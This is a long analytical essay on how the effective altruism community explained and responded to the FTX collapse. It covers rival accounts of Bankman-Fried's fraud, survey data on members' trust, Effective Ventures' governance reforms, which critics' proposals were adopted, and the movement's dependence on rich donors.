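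In the comments on *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe*, one critic used Bayes' rule to argue that if the collapse was more probable on the detractors' view of EA than on EA's view of itself, members should move towards the detractors' view, even when the detractors are spiteful. That shift may be small. Suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance to the claim that EA ideas double the risk of fraud by a large donor, and otherwise assumes the ideas have no effect. One fraud raises the odds on that claim from 1:4 to 1:2, or a probability of 33 percent. A single case would justify a much bigger shift only for a reader who already suspected a much larger effect.

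The same commenters disagreed about how surprising the fraud was. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who followed crypto news, called it a black swan and recalled that most people in finance had considered FTX serious and secure. Another commenter replied that an unregulated offshore exchange with a hedge fund on the side was the exact opposite of a black swan. The industry's record supports the second view. The founder of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange that failed in 2019, had secretly traded away his customers' deposits. Alex Mashinsky of the crypto lender Celsius and Do Kwon of Terraform Labs both pleaded guilty to fraud after their companies collapsed in 2022. None of these men came from EA, so large crypto frauds evidently can happen without its moral philosophy, though a proper base rate would also need a count of the honest firms.

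The conduct of EA's other rich donors also favours this explanation. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn have given for years without any comparable scandal. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX who supported longtermist causes, is only a partial exception, because his offence was a breach of regulations and much less serious than stealing customers' deposits. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to failing to maintain checks against money laundering, and received a presidential pardon in 2025.

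For a few days, some members could believe an even milder explanation, that Bankman-Fried had been busy and made a bad judgement call. *In defense of SBF* proposed this largely because he said so himself and had no history of lying on the record. The evidence at his trial contradicted it.

But the trial also weakened the idea of a lone criminal. Ellison, Nishad Singh and Gary Wang, the exchange's technical co-founder, pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. Ellison and Singh had been committed effective altruists too. Ellison testified that when she joined Alameda she would not have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets, and that she had grown more comfortable with it over time. The testimony could mean that a corrupt boss wore down decent people, or that they gave way more easily because they shared his ideas.

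### The bettor who never stops

The consequentialist explanation needs more premises:

1. A donor should value each extra dollar about as much as the last, because the ten-thousandth mosquito net protects a child as well as the first did. He should therefore take any bet that pays on average, however large.
2. Rules against lying and stealing bind only when breaking them would have worse results.
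3. Bankman-Fried believed both of these things and acted on them when he took the deposits.
4. He learned them from EA, or EA rewarded him for believing them.

Bankman-Fried defended his attitude to risk in public. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast about a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing the one we have. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing double or nothing, with a caveat about whether the two worlds would affect each other. Cowen objected that repeated play would surely leave nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

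A bettor starts with $1 million and stakes everything in each round, with a 51 percent chance of doubling it and a 49 percent chance of losing it all. His expected wealth grows by a factor of 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 each round. After *n* rounds it is 1.02ⁿ million dollars, but his chance of having any money left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Chance of having anything left | Fortune if he never loses | Expected wealth |
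|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | $2 million | $1.02 million |
| 5 | 3.5% | $32 million | $1.10 million |
| 10 | 0.12% | $1.02 billion | $1.22 million |
| 20 | 0.00014% | $1.05 trillion | $1.49 million |

After ten rounds, about 839 of every 840 such bettors have lost everything, but the remaining one has won so much that the average keeps rising. Someone who cares equally about each doubling of his money would stake only 2 percent of it per round, the difference between his chances of winning and losing. This rule is called the Kelly criterion, and Bankman-Fried had argued on Twitter in 2020 that a person in his position should bet well above the amount it gives.

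The premise that each extra dollar does as much good as the last is roughly true for a small donor, whose gains and losses hardly change what a cause can spend. It was false for Bankman-Fried, whose fund rivalled the largest in the field. Risk neutrality was a mistake even by his own standards, because AI safety groups could not have done a thousand times as much good with a thousand times his fortune, and his ruin hurt everyone who depended on him.

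The example also proves less about fraud than people tend to assume. The bettor knows the odds and stakes only his own money, so he robs nobody if he loses. Getting from that bet to FTX requires the premise about rules, and a consequentialist who calculated carefully would have counted the customers' losses, the probability of getting caught and the damage to every cause associated with Bankman-Fried. This is why philosophers in the movement insist on calling the consequentialism that would justify the fraud "naive". Traders with no interest in philosophy have also long hidden losses and doubled their bets.

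Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that Bankman-Fried accepted the premise about rules. She recalled him saying that he was a utilitarian, that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work, and that he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made the world more than twice as good. At sentencing, Judge Kaplan treated that willingness to gamble as a theme of the whole case. Ellison was a cooperating witness hoping for leniency, but her account matches what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen. It establishes his opinions, but not that he reasoned from them when Alameda's lenders wanted their money back. Because he denies the crime, he has never explained it.

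Some evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried's philosophy was partly for show. Days after the collapse, he agreed with the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later claimed he had meant corporate image-making. In a discussion of the podcast *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*, a listener asked how MacAskill could still think Bankman-Fried might have had altruistic motives when he had lived so lavishly. But people can live in luxury and still hold sincere beliefs, as many religious figures have, and Bankman-Fried did give away a great deal of money, although much of it belonged to other people.

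Whether EA taught him any of this depends on what EA's principles are. MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the community. Violet Hour (2022) doubted this in *FTX, 'EA Principles', and 'The (Longtermist) EA Community'*. In EA's defence, MacAskill had cited an essay by Karnofsky on the dangers of maximising, which said that EA mostly avoided those dangers because its members had good judgement, not because the ideas themselves protected against them. If so, a member with bad judgement could cause a disaster while still following the ideas. Violet Hour proposed that longtermists define their community by shared virtues of character and thought.

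The best reply to the claim that EA ideas led to the fraud is that thousands of people have absorbed the same books and podcasts and donated a tenth of their salaries without committing fraud. If the ideas did contribute to Bankman-Fried's crimes, they rarely have that effect. This should reassure anyone worried about ordinary members, but it is less reassuring about people with access to billions of dollars, because EA has had very few of them.

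### Weak governance

Fodor (2022), in *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA*, focused on how the community's groups were run rather than on philosophy. He was a long-standing member with no inside knowledge of FTX, and he presented the collapse as the latest in a series of failures. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had lost more than $100,000 to theft in 2009. The Centre for Effective Altruism had poor records, high executive turnover and too little board oversight between 2016 and 2019. 80,000 Hours had kept inadequate financial records in 2018. Fodor also cited reports of unhealthy power relations at MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and Leverage Research, a group on the movement's edge. His last example was the loose approach to boards and conflicts of interest at FTX and the Future Fund.

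Fodor thought these cases had a common cause. EA projects tend to start as small groups of young idealists who share a background, socialise together and sometimes date each other. They trust one another, they would rather discuss philosophy than bookkeeping, and nobody gains status by asking who audits the accounts. He wanted members to ask more often who answers to whom, who has a conflict of interest, and how a junior person can complain about a powerful one. He conceded that older organisations had improved, and that he had no data to show EA was worse than comparable movements.

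Several readers gave more examples in the comments on his post. One pointed out that five trustees at Effective Ventures were responsible for ten organisations, which looked impossible to do properly. A private equity investor distinguished governance, such as what boards decide, from controls, such as limits on who can move money and outside audits. He had heard EA leaders resist adding board members, and even accountants, for fear that newcomers would not share the mission.

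FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and MacAskill came to think that knowing this would have helped EA leaders more than pooling their opinions of Bankman-Fried. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy and had earlier overseen Enron after its collapse, told the court that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. The lack of controls explains how four or five people could take billions of dollars without needing anyone else at the firm to agree, though it doesn't explain Bankman-Fried's motive.

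It is hard to connect FTX's governance with EA's. As a commenter replied to Fodor, FTX was not an EA organisation. Some senior people were effective altruists, but most employees weren't, and even a charity with an excellent board would have had no say in how a Bahamian exchange kept its accounts. Professional investors put money into FTX without demanding a proper board, so EA culture isn't needed to explain why it lacked one. Another commenter noted that the person who stole from the Singularity Institute had been in charge of its finances, a role charities usually rely on for oversight. Ozzie, who ran one EA nonprofit and sat on the boards of two, thought non-EA charities were mostly mediocre at governance too, and had looked for good advisers without much success.

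Fodor's critique therefore better explains the movement's exposure to the fraud than the fraud itself. Stronger boards would have helped charities and grantees more than FTX's customers, as would heeding the 2018 warnings.

### A culture of loose honesty

Habryka's explanation is the most uncomfortable for members because it implicates them. In January 2023, when Lightcone was about to close its Berkeley offices, somebody asked him why he thought running them might have done harm. Habryka (2023) replied in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that FTX was an outlier in scale but not a "particularly huge outlier in terms of the underlying generators", meaning the habits that produced it. He thought people around him often had a somewhat deceptive relationship to the world and pursued aggressive plans on naive consequentialist grounds. If many people in a movement behave like that, one of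 them will eventually do it with a great deal of money. He added that he didn't feel confident about the details.

Some of his evidence came from a list of worries he had written in October 2022, before FTX fell, so hindsight can't have shaped it. Influential people had recently asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors, apparently to protect reputations. One of the posts was about how OpenAI didn't seem to take AI alignment seriously. None of the people who complained had first commented to argue that the post was wrong. He also believed that many people who called their work alignment research were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate.

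A newcomer described this deference in a comment on Fodor's post, writing that anyone who called themselves an effective altruist seemed to get credit for good intentions, which is safe in a small group where warnings travel quickly but dangerous in a large one. Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res in *A personal reflection on SBF* (2023), reported that a friend on the early Alameda staff had tried to warn people about Bankman-Fried. The friend was told, in effect, that if sociopaths were going to hold power, they might as well be EA sociopaths. Soares heard this second-hand, but if people did say it, they had recognized the danger and accepted it because they thought Bankman-Fried was on their side.

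A related complaint was about arrogance. A commenter on *I'm less approving of the EA community now than before the FTX collapse* said EA had succeeded early on by ignoring received wisdom about charity and trusting trials and cost-benefit analysis instead. The commenter argued that Bankman-Fried had likewise ignored received wisdom about accounting and corporate management, and that anyone with experience in those fields could have predicted the result.

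Habryka's critics made two good objections. Pressuring a moderator is very different from stealing $8 billion. Companies, universities and political parties also protect their reputations, so Habryka needed a comparison to show that EA was unusually deceptive, and he gave none. In the comments, David, a former Oxford philosopher, objected to the contrast between honest rationalists and compromised effective altruists. He argued that the Centre for Effective Altruism and MacAskill had been heavily involved in campaigns for global health and farm animals that had obviously worked, while the rationalist scene had produced more than its share of cult-like groups.

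If Habryka was right, other large EA donors should have turned out to be deceiving people in similar ways. The public record doesn't show that so far, but few of them hold other people's savings, so this is a weak test. His claim about everyday honesty is even harder for outsiders to check, since most of the conduct he had in mind took place in private messages.

### Did it matter whether he meant well?

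Much of this debate is about whether Bankman-Fried was a sincere altruist. Soares thinks that focusing on this question had already misled him once. In late 2020, a friend who had had bad experiences with Alameda asked him whether it would be good or bad if Bankman-Fried became very successful. Soares said it would probably be good, because he thought his friend was asking whether Bankman-Fried was secretly selfish, and he didn't believe that. The friend was worried about the harm Bankman-Fried would do in pursuing his goals, whatever they were.

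Soares says his mistake was to pit his evidence against itself. He had weighed reports of Bankman-Fried's ruthlessness against signs of his altruism, found that they roughly balanced, and concluded that he was unsure. He compared this to having strong evidence that Mars is in the east and almost equally strong evidence that it is in the west, which should make you wonder whether Mars moves rather than conclude that it is slightly more likely to be in the east. Everything Soares had heard was consistent with a man who wanted to do good and trampled on people in the process. He doesn't claim that seeing this would have revealed the theft. In the week FTX fell, a trader asked him whether Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money, and Soares replied that he would be pretty surprised.

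Three weeks after publishing this account, Soares (2023) turned it into general advice in *Enemies vs Malefactors*. He argued that most people who exploit a community are not consciously malicious. They tell themselves stories that justify their conduct, which makes them harder to detect, because other people are quite good at spotting deliberate malice. A community that guards only against deliberate malice will therefore miss most of the people who harm it. He compared this with newspapers, which seldom invent facts and mislead mostly by distorting true ones. He suggested the word "malefactor" for anyone who leaves a pattern of harm, intended or not, and advised treating arguments about malice as recreation.

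One reader of *Enemies vs Malefactors* recalled a cyclist on a college racing team who behaved outrageously because he didn't understand how badly he was breaking the norms. He improved after an official talked to him. Knowing his state of mind had changed what the team needed to do about him and other newcomers. Another reader proposed a test that doesn't require knowing someone's state of mind. Under this test, "mistakes" that keep benefiting the same person despite correction are intentional in every way that matters, since honest mistakes stop when somebody corrects them. A third feared that the label "malefactor" would encourage witch hunts, since it would include people who were only incompetent. Soares had admitted that he didn't know how to strengthen a community's defences without catching innocent people.

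Soares's advice is most useful for deciding whether to take someone's money or give him a position of trust. The 2018 complaints from Alameda were relevant to that decision whatever Bankman-Fried's motives were. The advice is less useful for deciding what a movement should teach. In a footnote to his personal reflection, Soares suspects that altruism may have made Bankman-Fried's conduct worse, because high stakes and a feeling of moral purity make excuses easier to find. If so, people who recruit idealists need to know it, and they can learn it only by asking about motives.

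### The explanation that later writers repeat

Later writers on the EA Forum have taken up the governance explanation more readily than any other. Robinson's October 2024 reflections on Effective Ventures and a July 2025 essay on structural flaws in the movement both linked to Fodor's post, though a writer may cite a post without accepting all of it. The explanation's appeal is easy to understand, because better boards and audits are useful whether Bankman-Fried was a sincere utilitarian or an ordinary crook, and adopting them doesn't require anyone to give up their philosophy.

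People still argue for the other explanations. Members who think EA has apologised enough still say that a con man deceived the movement, as Denis did in 2024. Some rationalists still cite FTX as a warning about capable people who combine naive consequentialism with skill at managing what others believe. In late 2023 forum users also linked to Soares's distinction outside discussions of FTX, in a bitter dispute over how Nonlinear, a small EA organisation, had treated its employees, and in a debate about whether dismissing Altman had made the world safer.

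## How much did members' trust and organisations' rules change after FTX?

Members thought less of their community after FTX, but most survey respondents still trusted its main organisations. The rules changed more than opinions did. Effective Ventures (EV) replaced both its boards, tightened its controls on money and donors, and then decided to break up. Almost nothing came of critics' calls for ordinary members to have a say in how the movement spends its money.

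### What members said in December 2022

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys effective altruists, was already running its 2022 survey when FTX collapsed. In December, it worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to add questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered. *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, by David Moss and Willem Sleegers (March 2023), reports that 58 percent said the crisis had given them concerns about the organisations that serve the whole movement, such as CEA. Fifty-five percent had new concerns about the community and its norms, 48 percent about the leaders of those organisations, and only 25 percent about EA's principles or philosophy. Respondents mostly blamed people and institutions, which fits the later popularity of the governance explanation.

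Thirty-one percent of respondents had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and CEA, in that order. But 38 percent were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. Moss and Sleegers left this result out of their opening summary, and a forum member later called it alarmingly high.

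Forty-seven percent of respondents wanted the community to spend significant time on the crisis even at the expense of other work, while 37 percent disagreed. They were more evenly split on whether the community should end up looking very different, with 39 percent in favour and 42 percent against. People who favoured global poverty and mental health as causes wanted more change than those who favoured work on AI and other long-term risks. The most involved members worried more than others about leaders and organisations, but were slightly less keen for the community to become very different.

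A commenter on the forum version of *FTX Community Response Survey Results* expected the movement to become more longtermist and more hardcore if it avoided reform, because people who wanted reform would drift away. Another replied that mildly and highly involved members differed only slightly in how much they wanted change, at about 4.2 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale, and that respondents weren't asked what kind of change they wanted. The second commenter was right about the numbers, but even a small gap matters if the people who least want change run the movement.

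### How far did satisfaction fall?

Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community on a ten-point scale, and also recalled their satisfaction at the start of November 2022. The average fell by 0.54 points and the median from 8 to 7. In June 2023, CEA staff gathered this and other polling in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA*, and concluded that the crash hadn't changed attitudes much overall.

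Several commenters thought this was much too cheerful. One pointed out that such satisfaction scores nearly always fall between about 7 and 9.5, since anyone who would answer 3 has probably left, so half a point is a large part of that range. Another analysed the 951 respondents who gave both ratings and found that satisfaction had fallen for 43 percent, stayed the same for 53 percent and risen for 4 percent. Two thirds of those whose satisfaction fell had dropped by a single point.

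The same commenter converted these figures into a "probability of superiority", which estimates how often people would say they had been happier before the crisis if they had to choose. It counts everyone whose rating fell, plus half of those whose rating didn't change, which gives 42.7 + ½ × 53.2 = 69.3 percent. With no effect, it would be 50 percent. The typical change was small, but many people's ratings changed, and almost all of those fell.

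These calculations depend on people remembering how they had felt a month earlier, before FTX collapsed. A follow-up survey showed how inaccurate such memories can be. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) compared what some respondents had said in late 2022 with what they remembered a year later. They had rated their satisfaction after the collapse at 7.4 on average, but recalled it as 6.9. That error is about as large as the entire fall in satisfaction reported in December 2022. The error in the December 2022 answers was probably smaller, because people had to think back only a month. People asked about "shortly after the FTX collapse" may also have been thinking of early 2023, when more bad news had come out.

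The 2022 survey opened before the collapse, so Moss and Sleegers could track satisfaction ratings by response date instead of relying on people's memories. Ratings fell after the crisis began, among highly involved and less involved members alike, though nobody knows by exactly how much. Moss and Sleegers also told commenters that, after adjusting for involvement, satisfaction was slightly higher than in 2020 before the collapse and lower than in 2020 after it. The overall average of 7.16 in *EA Survey 2022* doesn't show this fall because it pools answers from both periods.

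A harder problem is that respondents chose whether to take part. Of the people who reached the FTX questions in the main survey, 80.1 percent agreed to answer them, close to the 83.1 percent who had agreed to optional questions before the crisis, so few people seem to have declined because of the subject. But if the 1,012 people who agreed were 80.1 percent of everyone asked, then roughly 2,300 of the survey's 3,567 respondents never saw the questions there, mostly because they had already finished. Only 300 people used the separate link provided for them. Some of the 300 may have responded because they were angry, while angrier people may have left the movement and not responded at all. Moss and Sleegers acknowledged both possibilities and couldn't say which had the stronger effect.

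### A year later

The follow-up survey ran from December 2023 to early January 2024, shortly after the OpenAI board crisis, and had 398 respondents. Their average satisfaction was 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 recorded just after the FTX collapse, although they believed they had become more satisfied since then. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had also declined a little. Someone from CEA had predicted in a forum discussion that opinions would have moved back towards their pre-collapse level by the time of this survey.

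FTX was no longer the main complaint. Among the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 13 percent named it as a very important reason and 4 percent named OpenAI. More cited the choice of causes (22 percent), leadership (20 percent) or problems with diversity and inclusion (19 percent). Moss suggested that the scandals had damaged members' faith in leaders and made them more receptive to older grievances. That would explain why satisfaction stayed low after people had stopped talking about Bankman-Fried, but we can't tell from a list of reasons whether one caused another.

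Forty-six percent of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, and 26 percent didn't. This doesn't show that support for reform has grown since 2022, because the earlier question asked about a "very different" community, which is a much stronger demand. Forty-one percent agreed that EA had a "vacuum of leadership", but Moss gave this result little weight because the wording was somewhat leading and unhappy people tend to agree with negative statements.

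Nearly a third of respondents had also stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 15 percent had temporarily stopped promoting EA altogether. Only 3 percent had stopped donating. Here too, the people most likely to have stopped doing all of these things were the least likely to answer the survey.

### Did the movement shrink?

In October 2023, an anonymous forum member tried to avoid these problems by looking at what people did. The member collected public figures on donations, pledges, readership and events, and found that most began to fall when FTX failed.

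| Measure | Before the collapse | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EA newsletter | Gained about 289 subscribers a month | Lost about 153 a month |
| New pledges at Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away a tenth of their income | 2022 level | Down about 70% in 2023 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds, a set of pooled charitable funds | Grew year on year in every month since 2017 | Down 10% in early 2023 and 20% by September |
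| Money given through EA Funds, January to September | 2022 level | Down 23%, though still 6% above 2020 |
| Monthly logged-in users of the EA Forum | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Flat in the year to August 2023 |
| 80,000 Hours' website, podcast and advice service | Growing | A dip in early 2023, with little sign of a lasting effect |
| Attendance at the EA Global conference in London | 2022 level | Higher in 2023 |

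An employee of 80,000 Hours suggested that the slowdown was a return to normal growth after an unusual boom. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had come out in August 2022 with heavy publicity, so comparisons with the months just before the collapse make the slowdown look worse. The analyst replied that a boom might be expected to fade gradually, whereas these series had stopped growing suddenly, and the newsletter had begun to shrink after years of steady growth. Another member added that 2023 should have been a very good year because public interest in the dangers of AI had soared, so even flat numbers were a bad sign.

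The analyst chose not to explain why the numbers had fallen, and several things besides disgust could have contributed. The price of bitcoin had dropped by about two thirds in the year before FTX failed, which made some donors poorer. But that decline began too early to explain a change in trend in November 2022, and it can't explain why people read the forum less. CEA and others also cut back their outreach after the collapse, which probably explains some of the newsletter's losses. The Future Fund's money had disappeared. More scandals followed in early 2023, including an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and sexual misconduct by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of EV's British charity. The timing makes FTX the most likely trigger for the decline, but nobody has separated the effect of lost trust from that of lost money and advertising.

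People outside the movement seem to have barely noticed the FTX collapse. When Rethink Priorities surveyed American students, only 13 of the 233 who had heard of EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. But the interviewers had asked what EA was and where the students had come across it, and a commenter objected that someone might think less of EA because of the fraud and still not mention it in answer to those questions.

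### The recovery of 2025

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later acknowledged that engagement with its programmes had declined moderately in both 2023 and 2024. The decline was partly CEA's own choice. In *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson said that CEA had explicitly put growth aside during 2024 to build up the organisation, and would now make the first concerted effort since FTX to expand the community.

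The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) *Building Sustainable Momentum* reported that 20 to 25 percent more people took part at each level of involvement in 2025 than the year before, exceeding CEA's target of 7.5 to 10 percent. CEA staff repeated the figures in the *EA Organization Updates thread* (2026) and said that they had not increased spending, while its *CEA is growing again* stated more cautiously that costs hadn't risen disproportionately. A rise of 20 percent makes up for an earlier fall of up to 17 percent, so if the two years of decline were as moderate as CEA suggested, its programmes were probably back to about their size when FTX collapsed, or slightly larger.

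Other figures support this. EA Global in London drew almost 1,600 people in 2025, a record until the EA Connect conference drew 2,630 soon afterwards, according to the *Celebrating wins discussion thread*. Herbert and mariekedev (2026) reported in *EA Netherlands* that 87 people had finished the Dutch group's introductory course, up from 36, and that attendance at its conference had risen from 380 to 517. They took these numbers from an application to renew their grant, and CEA was also assessing its own work, so both had reason to choose flattering measures, although attendance is difficult to exaggerate by much.

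Growth doesn't show that trust has returned, because a student who joined in 2025 may have been at school when FTX failed and may never have trusted MacAskill or Beckstead. For longer-standing members, the best recent evidence is the 2024 survey, in which about 86 percent of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, but the survey missed people who had already left.

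### What the most radical critics wanted

In January 2023, about ten members published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words. They had started discussing it the previous summer and had written most of it before FTX collapsed. Most of them worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They stayed anonymous because they thought they could lose grants and jobs if they signed it.

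"Doing EA Better" argued chiefly that effective altruists needed to do more than correct their individual biases, because research on collective intelligence suggests that a group's judgement also depends on who belongs to it and how freely they disagree. It described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties or thirties who had studied philosophy, mathematics, computing or economics at an elite university. Organisations hired for "value alignment", which was supposed to mean a commitment to doing good but, according to the paper, meant accepting a package of beliefs that included utilitarianism, longtermism and a particular way of estimating risks. The paper argued that recruiting more people like this would add intelligence to the movement but few new ideas.

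They also argued that members welcomed shallow criticism, such as a correction to a cost-effectiveness estimate, but not deep criticism, such as an attack on a powerful person or a basic assumption. Their best example was a pseudonymous entry in a 2022 contest that offered prizes for criticism of EA. The entry warned about conflicts of interest and the danger of taking money from crypto billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, and it won no prize. Someone who posted a related comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried deleted it after readers heavily downvoted it.

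This is a striking case, but only one, and an essay can be badly argued even if its warning is correct. The authors' claim that deep critics lose funding is harder to assess, because they based much of it on things they had heard or seen in private. Their anonymity fits the fear they described, but it also kept readers from checking whether the fear was justified.

The proposals were to split the big funders into smaller independent bodies within three years and to make grant decisions collectively within five, with trials of methods such as rotating panels. EA organisations were to halve their reliance on EA funders and technology billionaires within ten years. Funders would publish lists of the sources whose money they would refuse, pay for deep criticism, and employ people who disagreed with the prevailing views. Every user of the EA Forum would have an equal vote.

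### What Effective Ventures changed

EV's trustees had more urgent problems. EV had started in 2011 as a home for two small projects and had grown to about a dozen, with combined budgets of more than $100 million. It had no chief executive. When FTX fell, its only in-house lawyer had been there since July 2022 and covered only the projects operating in Britain. In his October 2024 account of the reforms, Robinson wrote that some projects had also been spending money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were in effect drawing on general funds that EV had never allotted to them.

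EV hired chief executives for both charities, a full-time legal team and more experienced finance staff. It also set rules on how much money a project must keep in reserve and what happens if the project runs short. One reader pointed out that these rules would have mattered even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, because a crypto fortune could easily have halved in a year. Another warned against expecting too much of them, arguing that a charity that could permanently lose half its income without serious disruption is probably keeping too much money that others could use.

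Every trustee on both boards left. Some had burned out or wanted to do other work. Conflicts of interest had left MacAskill and Beckstead with little to do, Cotton-Barratt was the subject of the misconduct investigation, and Kagan resigned in protest. EV gave operational experience more weight when choosing their successors and made integrity an explicit requirement. Candidates had to declare conflicts of interest and list anything in their past that might cause controversy. EV also sought references, read candidates' social media and let the heads of its projects object. The work was heavy, and even after the chief executives arrived, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months.

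EV also began to check the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and allowed itself to refuse money over a donor's character, even without proof of a crime. As a result, at least one project decided not to approach a possible donor, although by October 2024 EV had never returned a gift on these grounds. Staff got clearer ways to report misconduct anonymously, with a choice of people to contact. Trustees and chief executives had to keep formal declarations of their outside interests up to date.

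Some of these changes would have happened without the collapse. According to Robinson, the trustees had begun discussing reforms before it. The allegations against Cotton-Barratt prompted the new rules on harassment. Robinson also said that EV had made none of the changes on the Charity Commission's recommendation. That is some evidence that EV learned the lesson on its own, but trustees who know that a regulator is examining them have good reason to make changes without being told to.

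The reforms did little for members' trust at first because few members knew about them. From November 2022, EV's staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. EV relaxed the rule considerably in February 2023, but some staff were still afraid to speak. That June, a commenter on the polling summary complained that leaders had gone silent for legal reasons and that no major changes seemed to have followed. By then EV had two new chief executives and had changed a good deal, but Robinson's full account didn't appear until sixteen months later. He believed the approval rule had seriously damaged the community's understanding of events and its trust in leaders. He was unsure whether it had been a mistake, since it may also have protected people from lawsuits they didn't deserve.

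### Breaking up the umbrella

After about a year of reforms, the trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation and close EV. Sharing a legal structure had been convenient, but it meant that a bad donor to one project could expose all the others to a lawsuit. This also explains some of the silence about FTX. CEA might have wanted to talk about it, but another project with no interest in the subject would have borne part of the legal risk.

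Giving What We Can became independent, and its former head credited EV with helping it start with sound rules. CEA included independence in its strategy for 2025 and 2026, and Robinson planned a five-person board for it. This move to independence is probably the most lasting change, because each organisation now gets trustees who oversee only one charity. It also means most of EV's new rules survive only where its former projects chose to keep them. Robinson advised those projects to consider their own needs before copying the $50,000 threshold.

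### Experience or shared values?

Robinson concluded that EA organisations often underrate experience compared with intelligence and value alignment. EV had relied on clever, committed people for work that needed lawyers and accountants. "Doing EA Better" makes a somewhat similar point.

West, CEA's former interim managing director, had believed the same thing and had made a spreadsheet of EV's major problems to prove it. To his dismay, outside experts had done better than effective altruists in some cases and worse in about as many. A colleague who tried the same exercise also got mixed results. Robinson replied that he wanted experience to count for more than it had, though not in every case, and that it was hard to know in advance which jobs needed it.

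The forum regular Jason doubted that the spreadsheet could settle the matter. He argued that an expert may fail simply because insiders have built the organisation around their own way of working and call the expert in only when something goes wrong. He compared this to putting a new player into an American football team that has trained for a different style of play. The objection is good, but it would also excuse almost any failure by an outsider. West had not published the spreadsheet, so nobody else could sort the cases.

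EV's recruitment shows that the preference for insiders remained strong. Robinson thought EV's American charity and CEA should have separate chief executives, partly because their interests could conflict. After a long search, EV found nobody else with enough operational experience and knowledge of the trade-offs specific to the movement, so Robinson kept both jobs, with reduced duties at EV.

### Which proposals did anyone adopt?

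Most of EV's reforms, such as those concerning chief executives and reserves, have no close counterpart in "Doing EA Better". Where the two overlap, "adopted" means only that the rule now exists, because EV didn't credit the critique for any of its changes.

| Proposal | What happened | Reason given for going no further | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | EV added anonymous channels and more contacts | | Adopted at EV |
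| Disclose conflicts of interest in grantmaking | EV formalised declarations, but for trustees and chief executives | | Partly adopted |
| Publish lists of unacceptable sources of money | EV keeps a private list of donors it would refuse | Some refusals rest on judgements of character, without evidence of a crime | Partly adopted |
| Hire more outsiders and dissenters | EV gave operational experience more weight; no comparable preference for dissenters | Trustees need to understand the wider movement | Partly adopted |
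| Halve reliance on EA funders and technology billionaires | CEA made more varied funding a goal for 2025–26 | | Partly adopted, as an aim |
| Pay for deep criticism and independent investigation | CEA and EV declined to run a public inquiry into FTX | Cost, and doubt that it would convince anyone | Abandoned |
| Split up the big funders | Open Philanthropy changed its name but stayed whole; EA Funds became part of CEA | | Abandoned |
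| Decide grants collectively | Forum users vote on how to divide a small yearly donation fund; large funders still decide for themselves | | Abandoned by the large funders |
| Give forum users equal votes | Users with more karma still have stronger votes | | Abandoned |

The proposals that got furthest were those that a charity's board could carry out alone and that any auditor would have recommended. The others required people to give up power. Moskovitz and Tuna would have had to let others allocate their fortune, and the forum's regulars would have had to accept votes that counted for less. The three-year deadline for splitting up the funders passed in January 2026, and Open Philanthropy's successor remained a single organisation.

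Self-interest is an obvious explanation, but there are also practical objections. Donors who lose control of their money can stop giving. The movement also has no membership list, so a collective vote would first need a rule about who may take part. A loose rule would let anyone with an internet connection help decide how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Under a strict rule, somebody would have to decide who counts as an effective altruist, and the authors wanted to spread that kind of power more widely.

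## Did the community become less dependent on a few rich donors?

In the spring of 2022, effective altruists were complaining that the movement had too much money. Bankman-Fried's fortune had raised expectations so quickly that members published at least seven popular posts about the problem between March and May. FTX's collapse ended the discussion before it was resolved. jenn (2025) reopened it in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* because employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, looked likely to become very rich. Many people in the AI industry knew effective altruism well and intended to donate to its causes.

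### The argument about easy money

A member called CitizenTen posted "The Vultures Are Circling" in April 2022. In the passage that jenn quotes, CitizenTen reports that people online were advising one another to win EA grants by pretending to care about a cause, and that some had set up chat groups for gaming the applications. The Atlas Fellowship was offering scholarships of $50,000 with no conditions, more than most adults earn in a year. CitizenTen thought the gaming was an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people start aiming at it. If a grantmaker rewards signs of altruism, some applicants will learn to display them.

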